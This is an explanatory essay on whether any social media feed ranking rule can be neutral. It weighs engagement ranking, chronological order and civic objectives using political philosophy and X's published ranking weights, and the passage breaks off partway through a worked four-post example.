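# Is Any Social Media Feed Neutral? Engagement Ranking, Chronological Order and Civic Objectives

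## Social media feeds and the claim that no ranking rule is neutral

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open a service such as Instagram, Facebook or X (called Twitter until 2023). A ranking rule determines which posts appear in the feed and in what order. It can simply put the newest post first, or it can use machine-learning models to predict how each user will react to each post. Platforms, legislators and researchers disagree about which rule is best. Some researchers want rules with an openly social purpose, such as making supporters of rival political parties less hostile to each other. A common reply to the obvious objection that feeds should be neutral is that no feed has ever been neutral.

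### Why a feed needs a rule

People follow more accounts than they have time to read. Instagram began in 2010 by showing photos in a single chronological stream. By 2016, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from their close connections, according to *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works* (Mosseri, 2021). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was defending the company's switch away from chronological order, so the figure comes from an interested party, but the general point is hardly in dispute. The 1,256 American X users studied in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) saw an average of 158 posts a day in the summer of 2024, with a median of 94. Anyone who follows a few hundred busy accounts will have more posts than that to read.

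People pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and many never reach the bottom. Small changes in visibility can also compound, because a post travels further when the people who see it share it. In Narayanan's simplified model of a social network, cutting the chance that a user would see a post by 10% barely changed how far it spread, but cutting it by 20% shrank its reach tenfold and confined it to the poster's immediate network. The exact numbers apply only to this model, but they illustrate how a platform might take away most of a post's audience without deleting anything. Moving a post lower in this way is usually called downranking.

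Dean Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, told a US Senate subcommittee that a platform can put 100 posts in more than 10<sup>156</sup> different orders, which exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. No company can compare them all, so platforms usually give each post a score and sort by it. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* (2026) describes a current example. The system gathers posts from the accounts a user follows and removes those that break Instagram's guidelines. A lightweight model then selects roughly 700, and the system scores and ranks about 500 of them, so a user who stops after 100 posts sees a fifth of those ranked.

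### Three rules

Engagement ranking orders posts by a weighted sum of the predicted chances that the user will like, reply to, share or otherwise act on them. It is the core of the main feed on most large platforms.

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Instagram still offers one as an option, under the label "Following".

A civic objective is a goal for society written openly into a ranking rule. For example, Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down people's feeds on X. X's own system had already ranked those feeds, so a civic objective can be added to engagement ranking without replacing it.

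### Hostility between parties, and how researchers measure it

*Interventions to reduce partisan animosity*, a review by Hartman, Blakey and colleagues (2022), defines partisan animosity as negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards supporters of the opposing party. The researchers distinguish it from disagreement about issues, which they consider normal in a democracy and sometimes useful. For example, two neighbours can vote for opposite tax policies without disliking each other.

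Affective polarization also refers to dislike of the opposing party's supporters, but researchers often measure it relative to the warmth people feel towards their own side. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100 degrees, with 50 meaning neither warm nor cold. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a polarization score of 50. If they later give their own party 85 and the other party still 25, the score rises to 60, although their view of the other side has not changed. Some studies avoid this problem by reporting only the rating of the other side, as Piccardi and colleagues did.

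The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, has included thermometer questions about the parties or their supporters since 1964. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) shows that the average rating of the opposite party in interviews fell from 48 degrees in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. A change of wording may explain some of that fall. Until 1982 the questions were about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and since then they have been about the two parties, which people tend to rate lower than the parties' supporters. A cold rating also doesn't necessarily show hostility, since the question mentions only favourability and warmth.

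People disagree about whether anyone should try to raise these numbers. Good Authority suggests that cooler feelings are a reasonable response to parties whose plans for the country increasingly differ. Hartman and colleagues hold that animosity is bad in itself, and that people can fiercely oppose a policy while respecting the rights and dignity of those who support it. A platform that tries to reduce animosity therefore takes a position that some informed people reject.

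### The case that feeds already embed values

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023), by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, is the fullest early statement of the argument. The thirteen Stanford researchers, from fields including computer science, psychology and law, wrote that feed algorithms "encode notions of what content or behaviors are 'good'", whether or not anyone states those notions explicitly. They use a definition from psychology, in which a value is a belief about a desirable end state.

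Bernstein and colleagues draw their evidence from how companies build and test ranking rules. On Twitter, which had published its code, models predicted whether a user would reply to a post, share it, visit the author's profile or mark the post as uninteresting, and the system combined the predictions into a single score. Platform engineers test changes to the rule on measures such as how many people open the app each day. The scoring favors posts that individuals react to, and the testing favors feeds that they come back to. Bernstein and colleagues describe the values behind both stages as personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. They do not object to these values, and they note that people join social media looking for good experiences. They object that companies hardly consider effects on groups and on society when building and testing the rules.

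In one of their cases, Facebook knowingly chose between values. It tried downranking posts that its users had judged "bad for the world", then cancelled the change because people used Facebook less. Both versions of the feed were technically possible, and no fact about ranking could settle which result Facebook should care about more, so the company had to decide.

Bernstein and colleagues also recognise that platforms do more than maximise engagement, which popular critics often overlook. Facebook, for instance, surveyed users to find posts that people click on but dislike, and trained models to rank such posts lower. Platforms also remove or demote posts that break their rules. Bernstein and colleagues consider these measures real but piecemeal, each a response to a particular failure.

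The argument is weaker when it names the values that engagement ranking serves. The commentary offers no measurements to show that likes and return visits track agency, enjoyment and stimulation, and the fit is not obvious. People may like a post out of loyalty to a friend. Bernstein and colleagues themselves cite research in which American users prized positive emotions but were more influenced by posts full of anger, disgust and fear, so a rule that counts reactions may show people many posts they do not enjoy. The claim that engagement ranking treats something as good still stands, but this casts doubt on the commentary's account of what that something is. Bernstein and colleagues are also unsure how much harm engagement ranking does overall. It can help members of a marginalised group find one another, but also help the people who harass them find an audience.

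The commentary proposes choosing values openly. A model would score each post on measures adapted from social science, and those scores would be added to the ranking. The commentary leaves open who should choose the values. *Alexandria* (2025), a later system that builds on the commentary, lets users pick their own from a library of 78. The *Alexandria* paper criticizes earlier work for having researchers or platforms select the values and giving users no say.

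### From engagement ranking to chronological order

Nearly all of this evidence concerns engagement ranking, but the conclusion is broader. *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a shorter version by the same thirteen researchers for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, states flatly that "There is no 'neutral' here". But predicted replies and daily-user targets are features of engagement ranking, and a chronological feed can work without them. A critic could accept everything the commentary establishes about engagement and conclude that platforms should go back to showing the newest post first.

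The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a bill in the US Congress, proposed to make platforms liable for some of the content they rank. It exempted orderings that a reasonable user would find obvious, such as chronological, alphabetical and random order. In *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Lum and Lazovich read the exemptions as a guide to what the bill's drafters might have considered neutral.

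Extending the argument to chronological order therefore requires support from other sources. Eckles had told the Senate that "algorithms are unavoidable here", since sorting posts by time is an algorithm too. That is true but proves little about neutrality, because an algorithm can still favour nobody. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) wrote in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* that chronological feeds "are not neutral", because they reward accounts that post often and have no defence against spam. Lum and Lazovich added that the list of accounts a person follows is not a neutral starting point, since the platform's earlier recommendations helped to shape it.

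These writers wanted to know how to measure "amplification", the extra reach that a ranking rule gives to a post, not to defend civic objectives. They show that chronological order has winners and losers. It is less clear that it therefore embeds a value. That depends on whether "neutral" describes a rule's aim, its effects or its treatment of different users.

### The argument in four steps

A baseline is the feed that serves as the standard of comparison for another feed. The claims above combine into what one can call the no-neutral-baseline argument:

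1. Every ranking rule orders posts by some criterion.
2. Choosing a criterion favours some contested values over others.
3. So no ranking rule is neutral.
4. So "it is not neutral" cannot by itself be a reason to prefer the existing rule to one with a civic objective.

Step 1 is close to a definition. Even a random shuffle satisfies it, with chance as the criterion.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Stray and colleagues observe that attention is limited, so showing more of one kind of post means showing less of the others. Every rule therefore favours some *posts*. The claim about *values* also requires that any reason for picking a criterion rests on a value that people dispute. This seems plausible for engagement ranking, as the Facebook case illustrates, but it is less clear for alphabetical order. Sorting by username would help Aaron and hurt Zoe, yet it is hard to say what value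 anyone would be promoting by choosing it, except perhaps the value of refusing to judge posts at all. The main question for both alphabetical and chronological order is whether that refusal is one more contested value or just what people mean by neutrality.

Step 4 removes one objection to civic objectives but gives no argument in their favour. It would equally remove that objection to a rule written to help one party win elections, which most people who accept the argument would presumably want to reject on other grounds. A defender of chronological order can also reply that neutrality comes in degrees, so a rule that isn't fully neutral may still be more neutral than its rivals. That reply does not refute step 4, since "less neutral" is a different complaint from "not neutral", but it could restore much of the original objection's force.

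Are steps 1 to 3 true of chronological feeds as well as engagement-ranked ones? If so, how much does step 4 help someone who wants to put a civic objective into a feed?

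## What it would mean for a ranking rule to be neutral

Many liberal political philosophers hold that a state should be neutral between its citizens' "conceptions of the good", or their views about what makes a life worth living. Critics reply that no law is neutral. The dispute has produced several definitions of neutrality, which also apply to feeds.

### Aim, effect and treatment

The political theorist Alan Patten describes policy-making as a sequence of three parts: a state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the policy's effects. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), he argues that most philosophers have looked for neutrality in the intentions or the effects and have neglected the policy itself.

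Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote the philosopher John Rawls's version, in which the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. If a platform ranks posts by predicted replies because replies bring in advertising money, it is neutral between political parties in this sense, even if one party's posts do better. It would stop being neutral if its owner ordered engineers to boost one candidate.

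A ranking rule has neutrality of effect if it favours no side in practice. If a new rule raises the views of one party's posts by 10% and lowers the other's by 10%, its effect is not neutral relative to the old feed, whatever the company intended. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper about conflicting principles for responsible AI, reports that Rawls called this kind of neutrality "undoubtedly impossible", because institutions such as schools inevitably make some ways of life more popular than others.

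The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had a stricter idea that combines the two. As Iwasa (2010) explains in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Raz reserved the term "principled neutrality" for people who act as they do because it helps or hinders each party equally. A chronological feed that happened to give two parties the same exposure would have only what Raz called by-product neutrality.

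Patten criticizes both intentions and effects as tests of neutrality. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion official because they expect people to respect the state more if it has a church, and they have no opinion on whether the religion is true. Their intention is neutral between religions, but most people would call the policy plainly non-neutral. The effects test, by contrast, is so strict that almost no policy passes, because even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive.

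Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. In one of Patten's examples, a local authority opens a field to any group that signs up to play a team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never have enough players for a proper game. The authority has treated both groups alike, although the softball players gain far more.

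A chronological feed can work in much the same way. Suppose a user follows ten accounts, nine of which post twice a day while the tenth posts 22 times. The feed orders every post by the same rule, but the tenth account fills 22 of the day's 40 places.

A rule can apply to everybody and still treat people unequally, though. Patten imagines an authority that spends public money on a lacrosse facility and builds nothing for other sports. Anyone may use the facility, but the policy singles out an activity that only some people value. Likewise, a feed that boosts every video applies one rule to all users but favours those who like making videos. To apply the test, someone has to decide which rival activities deserve equal accommodation, and people may disagree about that as well.

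These definitions apply to platforms more easily than the duty to be neutral does. Patten argues that governments should be neutral out of fairness to the citizens they tax and regulate, and says this reason doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. Fisher and colleagues think the concepts apply to private AI developers too, but also note that companies have free-speech rights.

### Rules that ignore what posts say

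People who call chronological order neutral often seem to mean that it is content-blind, which means it orders posts without regard to what they say. American free-speech law contains a related but weaker idea, since the First Amendment prohibits the government from restricting speech because of the views it expresses. A rule that ranked every post about politics lower would ignore which side a post supported, but it would not be content-blind, because the platform would have to identify the political posts.

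A content-blind ranking rule can also treat people unequally. For example, a platform could put its owner's posts at the top of every feed, whatever they said. Nor does equal treatment require content-blindness. A rule that lowers hostile posts, like the one Piccardi and colleagues tested, depends on what posts say but can apply the same standard to Democrats and Republicans.

The table applies the four tests to four possible rules, taking the sides to be two rival parties.

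| Ranking rule | Neutral in aim? | Neutral in effect? | Neutral in treatment? | Content-blind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Yes, if the platform has no partisan motive | Only if the parties' supporters happen to gain equally | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted engagement | Yes, if the platform wants only engagement | Only if both parties' posts attract similar reactions | Yes, if the same formula applies to both | Not if the models use what posts say |
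| Lower hostile posts from either party | Yes, if the platform wants less hostility on both sides | Only if both parties' supporters lose equally | Yes, if the scoring is equally accurate for both | No |
| Lower one party's posts | No | No | No | Not if the platform identifies them by what they say |

The answers depend on who the sides are. Ranking hostile posts lower may treat the parties alike while still putting combative people at a disadvantage to polite ones, and someone who thinks the other party deserves contempt could fairly say that the platform has taken a side. Patten's theory offers the platform a partial defence, which is that a state owes no neutrality to conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination, meaning their ability to live by their own values. By analogy, a platform might owe no neutrality to calls for stripping opponents of the vote,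 though that exception is much harder to extend to rudeness.

### Search engines and the problem of relevance

A similar dispute arose over web search. In June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and the British price-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s, although it still ranked highly on Yahoo and Microsoft. Its founders, Adam and Shivaun Raff, later started a campaign for "search neutrality", the principle that search engines should rank pages solely by relevance.

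In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, the law professor James Grimmelmann argues that search is inherently subjective because a search engine has to guess what many different users want, but that a regulator needs an objective standard to judge the results against. Grimmelmann thinks most arguments for search neutrality either avoid this problem or impose a standard of right and wrong results that users would not have chosen. Grimmelmann expected neutrality proposals to make results spammier, more confusing and less diverse.

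This criticism applies even more strongly to feeds that try to predict what users want, since someone opening a feed hasn't typed a query. It applies less well to chronological feeds, because many people can use a feed sorted by date, while sorting search results by date would make most searches useless. A regulator could also check a chronological feed's order without guessing anyone's intentions.

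A regulator can establish that a company has favoured itself without first defining a perfectly neutral ranking. Despite general doubts about neutral search, a complaint against Google succeeded in 2017, when the European Union fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over rivals, including Foundem.

The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown, who recounts the Foundem case, tries to explain how both things can be true. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2024) defines neutrality relative to a system's aim. A system is neutral only if values external to that aim play no role in how it delivers its results. For example, suppose an agency has a legal duty to distribute vaccines so as to save the most lives. It is not neutral if it withholds them from provinces that a rival party governs. Unlike fairness, neutrality in this sense is descriptive, because it concerns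 which values influence the results and leaves open whether they should.

Phillips-Brown argues that, on this definition, a search engine that aims at relevance cannot be neutral. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, but otherwise covers forest fires and an obscure storm. Another explains hurricanes only briefly, but covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative about hurricanes, while the second covers a more similar kind of disaster and a more widely discussed storm. Informativeness, similarity and prominence are all dimensions of relevance, but the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each should count. The weights have to depend on some other value, even if it is only the company's wish to save computing power.

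Knowing the searcher's purpose would sometimes settle how much weight each dimension should get, but not always. A child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that makes one dimension matter more than another.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six, each candidate has a one-in-six chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. A randomly shuffled feed has the same problem, because giving every post an equal chance favors accounts that post more.

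Phillips-Brown extends the argument to any system whose aim does not fully determine its results. Engagement ranking seems to be such a system, because aiming for likes, replies and shares does not determine how many likes a reply is worth. A platform could instead pick a single target, such as the number of people who return each day, and tune the weights to maximise it. The company would then have fewer choices to make based on other values, though it would still have to decide, for example, whether to count returns over a week or a year.

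Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is impossible for "many—if not most" algorithmic systems, which allows for exceptions. Chronological order is largely one, because the aim of showing the newest post first determines the whole order apart from details such as whether a shared post counts as new.

Passing the test this way is a rather small achievement, however, because a platform can also pass by changing its aim. If a feed's acknowledged purpose includes reducing partisan hostility, a hostility score serves that purpose and does not count against the feed's neutrality. Phillips-Brown distinguishes a system's stated aim from its intended one, so a feed advertised as chronological would still be biased relative to its stated aim if the company secretly added such a score. But once the company is open about its aim, the dispute is about whether that aim is good.

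Phillips-Brown also separates two roles for external values. They *complement* an aim when they fill a gap that it leaves, and *override* it when they rank a result that serves the aim less well above one that serves it better. If a gap is unavoidable, people can sensibly object to which value fills it, but not to some value filling it. This point comes close to step 4 of the no-neutral-baseline argument, and it supports well the use of a civic objective to break near-ties in an engagement-ranked feed. It is weaker support for a rule that pushes down a post the user would very probably have replied to, because there the civic objective overrides engagement. A platform defending such a rule has to argue that engagement alone was not worth pursuing.

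### If influence is unavoidable

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a parallel argument about choice architecture, which is how the setting in which people choose is arranged. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) describes a hypothetical cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. The director could arrange it to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or maliciously try to make them obese. The food must go in some order, and Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend the second or third option.

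Thaler and Sunstein support this with evidence from American workplace pension plans. In one study they cite, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employers enrolled workers automatically and let them opt out, rather than requiring them to sign up. They point out that making each worker decide, which an employer might do to stay out of the matter, is also a design with its own effect on enrolment. In their view, people overlook such effects when a starting point seems "natural and obvious". Chronological order is a good candidate for such a starting point. Sunstein has since applied the point to the internet, writing in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that "No website lacks a design".

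The analogy with civic objectives is imperfect. Thaler and Sunstein defend steering people towards what is good for *them*, and a customer can see the desserts and take one anyway. A civic objective serves society, users may enjoy their feeds less as a result, and they may not notice which posts have moved. The analogy supports the claim that a platform will influence people whatever it does, but not the claim that all kinds of influence are equally acceptable.

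The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch defended that difference in a 2010 reply, which Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They conceded that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they argued that deliberate shaping remains different even if people would have chosen just as badly without it, because "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". On this view, a feed designed to warm users' feelings towards the other party imposes somebody's will on them, whereas a chronological feed influences them without anyone intending the effect.

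This is probably the best reply to the claim that influence is unavoidable, but it does little to defend most existing feeds. Engagement ranking is also designed to steer people, by getting them to react and come back. Anyone who objects to deliberate steering as such should object to it too, and would end up defending something like chronological order.

It is also unclear whether influence still counts as unplanned once the designer knows about it. Iwasa repeats an example that Raz borrowed from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. He knows that if he refuses, the older and stronger child will win. Raz takes the example to show that staying neutral can be unfair. A platform that learns that newest-first order favours certain accounts, and keeps it, is in much the same position. It still does not intend the result, so Hausman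 and Welch's distinction still applies, but it can no longer claim that the result has nothing to do with its decisions.

*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen, 2022) uses this kind of involvement to answer the objection. Pedersen argues that because designers unavoidably contribute to what people choose, they may consider which choices they are contributing to. A designer who does so is often deciding about their own conduct, within their "legitimate sphere of control", rather than substituting their judgment for anyone else's. A platform could similarly say that it declines to help spread hostility, and that users remain free to be hostile without its help. The strength of this argument depends on what falls within a platform's legitimate sphere. A company that carries much of a country's political conversation has a weaker claim to arrange things as it likes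 than a cafeteria has.

Another answer focuses on who controls the designer. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, argues that governments can steer choices without imposing an alien will on citizens if the steering is suitably transparent and under democratic control. A platform could publish its ranking rule fairly easily, but democratic control is a much harder condition for a private company to meet.

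### Whether neutrality comes in degrees

A platform might still get closer to neutrality even if it can't be perfectly neutral. Fisher and colleagues take this view of political neutrality in AI systems. They argue that perfect neutrality is impossible because moderate views are also a political position, and taking no position tends to favour the stronger side. They still think developers should approximate it, and quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

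Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, mostly with chatbots in mind. For instance, a model can refuse political questions or present every reasonable viewpoint. A feed could similarly remove political posts or reserve space for each viewpoint. These two approaches are nearly opposite, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that both have drawbacks. Refusing is even-handed but unhelpful. Presenting every view can overwhelm people and make weak claims seem more credible than they are, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. The eight techniques do not form a single scale for ranking systems by neutrality.

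Iwasa reads Raz differently, as arguing that a state can neither achieve neutrality nor approximate it. One argument Iwasa takes from Raz's book is that whether an action counts as neutral depends on what one compares it with, and there may be no rational ground for preferring one comparison to another. Suppose that one party's supporters run half the accounts a user follows but write 60% of the posts. A feed that gives them 60% of the space is neutral relative to posts, but it gives them ten percentage points more than their share of accounts. Cutting their space to 50% would make the feed neutral relative to accounts but leave them ten points below their share of posts. Neither feed is closer to neutral unless someone chooses posts or accounts as the baseline.

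The two readings of Raz are easier to reconcile than they seem. We can speak of degrees of neutrality once we fix a baseline, but it is difficult to fix one.

Iwasa shows that a state can approximate neutrality more closely by supplying something nobody wants. If three people want the state to supply some good at levels of −4, 1 and 6, no level is equally far from all three. But at a level of 1,000, their distances are 1,004, 999 and 994, which are nearly equal in proportion. Alphabetical order is a bit like this, because it might disappoint every faction about equally, but that is a weak reason to use it.

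Feeds are easier to compare on content-blindness than on effects. If two feeds differ only in how much weight they give a hostility score, the one with the smaller weight is closer to content-blind, and we can tell this without knowing how many posts each party's supporters wrote. So a defender of chronological order who calls it "more neutral" makes a clear claim if they mean that the ranking depends less on what posts say, but a claim about its effects has no clear meaning until they name a baseline.

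### Which senses make step 3 true

Step 3 of the no-neutral-baseline argument is that no ranking rule is neutral. If this means neutrality of effect, it is true in practice. Any order gives some posters more attention than others, and a rule with even effects relative to one baseline would almost certainly have uneven effects relative to another. But free-speech protections are also not neutral in effect, and few people conclude that they favor one side in an objectionable way.

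Step 3 is false for content-blindness, since chronological, alphabetical and random order are all content-blind. It is also false for neutrality of aim and neutrality of treatment between political parties. A platform can adopt newest-first order because it is cheap to run, without intending to help either party, and apply it to both.

A supporter of the argument may answer that refusing to judge posts is itself a contested value. Iwasa makes a similar point about states, quoting the legal scholar Michael Perry's view that there is no neutral justification for neutral politics. Patten accepts that neutrality rests on values that are not neutral, but denies that this is a problem. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway purely to keep Sweden's friendship. Its reason would be self-interested, but it would still be neutral between Denmark and Norway.

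Likewise, refusing to judge a feed's posts can be a contested value and also be what people mean by neutrality. Choosing any criterion, even alphabetical order, may therefore favour some contested values (step 2) without making step 3 true in every sense. Someone who objects to a civic objective because it is not content-blind can accept step 2 and still reject step 3.

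## What engagement ranking and chronological order each reward

Step 2 of the no-neutral-baseline argument is that choosing a criterion favours some contested values over others. For engagement ranking, outsiders can now check much of this against published code. Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X went further in August 2026, releasing its filters, core ranking system and the parameters that weight different signals. The release is unusually detailed, though nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes.

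### How engagement ranking works

Engagement ranking gives each post a score by multiplying every predicted chance by a weight and adding up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ·P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like or a reply, and wᵢ is the weight for that action. The system then sorts posts by score. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order, because doubling all of them doubles every score.

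Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by Engagement* that the best predictors of whether a user will engage with a post are often how much that user has engaged with similar posts and how much other users have engaged with this one. More complicated models help mainly when there is little engagement history.

Past engagement partly reflects past rankings, though. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) studied Reddit's largest politics community using a public copy of the site's ranking code. From posts with nearly tied scores, Moehring estimated that moving from second place to first increased a post's comments by 43.6%. A model that learns from comments can therefore overrate posts that drew them because of their position, unless its designers correct for that.

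*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, describes the full ranking process. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others that a model selects as promising. For each post it makes about sixty predictions, including the chances that the user will like, reply to or report it, and how many seconds they will look at it. It computes a weighted sum of these predictions and makes several adjustments. It then selects the 50 highest-scoring posts, more than the 35 it will show, because later checks may remove some.

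Social Media Today, drawing on an analysis by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, gives these approximate weights:

| Predicted action | Weight in X's August 2026 code |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
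| Report the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights apply to the chance that a particular user will act on a post, not to the number of people who already have. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that a user will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points in that user's feed, about what it would gain from a 47% chance of a like. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes.

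Engineers then test changes to the rule by giving the new version to some users and comparing them with everyone else. According to Cunningham, the company's leaders care most at this stage about long-run retention, usually measured by daily active users, and would give up a lot of engagement to get more of it. They rank by engagement anyway because, as Narayanan explains in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, there is no good way to connect the choice of a single post to whether someone is still using the service next year. Likes and replies, by contrast, provide feedback on every post.

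### Where the value choices are

A platform that ranks by engagement has to decide which actions count. In 2018, for example, Facebook introduced a measure called "Meaningful Social Interactions", which Narayanan describes as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Reading a long post carefully without responding to it added nothing to that average. By calling these interactions "meaningful", Facebook expressed a view about what social media is for, and people who mainly want to read might not share it.

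Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos to maximise clicks, which encouraged misleading and sexualised thumbnails. It then switched to watch time. Cunningham reports that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. X may be moving in a similar direction. In the August code each predicted second of viewing had a weight of only 0.004, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. By October Elon Musk was saying that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

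The weights are another choice, and X has changed one of them for an openly social reason. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that predicted replies had been the biggest contributor to users seeing "ragebait", because angry replies led the system to show people more of what had angered them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that X then gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a smaller change in the code, which adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, making it four times as large. Bier gave no data for the effect he described, so that claim deserves some caution too.

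But whatever its size, the change shows that somebody at X preferred conversations between friends to arguments between strangers. Most users would probably agree with that preference, though someone who uses X mainly to challenge politicians might not.

A large weight doesn't always mean that a company values an action highly. X's code also adjusts the weights for how common each action is. If users are ten times as likely to like a post as to reply to it, a reply weight ten times as large gives the two actions roughly equal influence, though giving them equal influence is still a choice.

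The weights also change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading of the code, Mick found that a like was worth 0.708 in a release from late 2026, and that the penalty for "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. The same release checks for a label on posts that seem to fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies to posts with this label don't count. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code.

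Bernstein and colleagues objected that companies hardly consider groups and society. The engagement score depends only on how the person looking at the feed is likely to react, so if a post insults a group of people who will never see it, their reactions don't affect its place in that feed. A daily-user target also counts people who come back out of habit the same as people who come back happily.

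X's adjustments do take some other interests into account. X can lift a post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, so that newcomers get some exposure. It multiplies by 0.75 the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It can also rearrange posts after ranking them so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. X also added a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections because of the country's electoral law.

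Platforms also use surveys and content rules, as Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Instagram, report in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that the platform does not recommend some sensationalist or misleading posts, however many reactions they attract. Such corrections support the argument that there is no neutral baseline, because someone has to decide what to ask users or what counts as sensationalist.

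Many of these corrections also help retention. Facebook lowers the ranking of posts containing pleas for likes and of links to pages full of advertisements, and Cunningham says experiments usually confirmed that such changes kept more people on the service. But Cunningham reports that retention often falls when a platform shows fewer "sensitive" posts, a category that includes nudity, abuse, hate speech and extremely partisan politics. A platform that shows fewer of them anyway accepts lower retention for some other reason, such as a moral duty or pressure from advertisers.

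Companies are often reluctant to admit this. Cunningham describes platforms that want "a garden with no weeds" but also clean hands. In 2020, managers told engineers on Facebook's feed to avoid words like "trust", "quality" and "authority", and to talk only about what users prefer. Platforms also test several wordings of a survey question and choose one partly by how well the answers match their own measures of sensitive content. A ranking rule based on such a survey therefore partly reflects the company's preferences, even though it appears to defer to users.

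Correcting engagement ranking can reduce engagement by a fairly small amount. Moehring modelled the effect of promoting news publishers with high credibility ratings in Reddit's politics community. Promoting them as much as possible cut total engagement by 5.0%. A more moderate version raised their share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points and cut total engagement by only 2.0%. These estimates come from a model of commenting rather than a change to the actual feed, but they suggest that a platform can pursue another aim without giving up engagement altogether.

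### Four posts in different orders

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose that a user opens an app and four posts are available, with these predicted chances of a like, a reply and a share:

| Post | Age | Like | Reply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a friend's photo | 2 hours | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B: a partisan attack | 5 hours | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| C: local news | 1 hour | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
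| D: a post from an account that posts 20 times a day | 5 minutes | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that a like is worth 1 point and a reply or a share is worth 10. The photo scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.40. The partisan attack scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.06 = 1.50, although the user is half as likely to like it.

If each reply or share is instead worth half a point, the photo scores 0.21 and the attack 0.17, so the photo moves to the top. The models' predictions are the same in both cases.

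| Rule | Scores of A, B, C and D | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 10, share 10 | 0.40, 1.50, 0.24, 0.01 | B, A, C, D |
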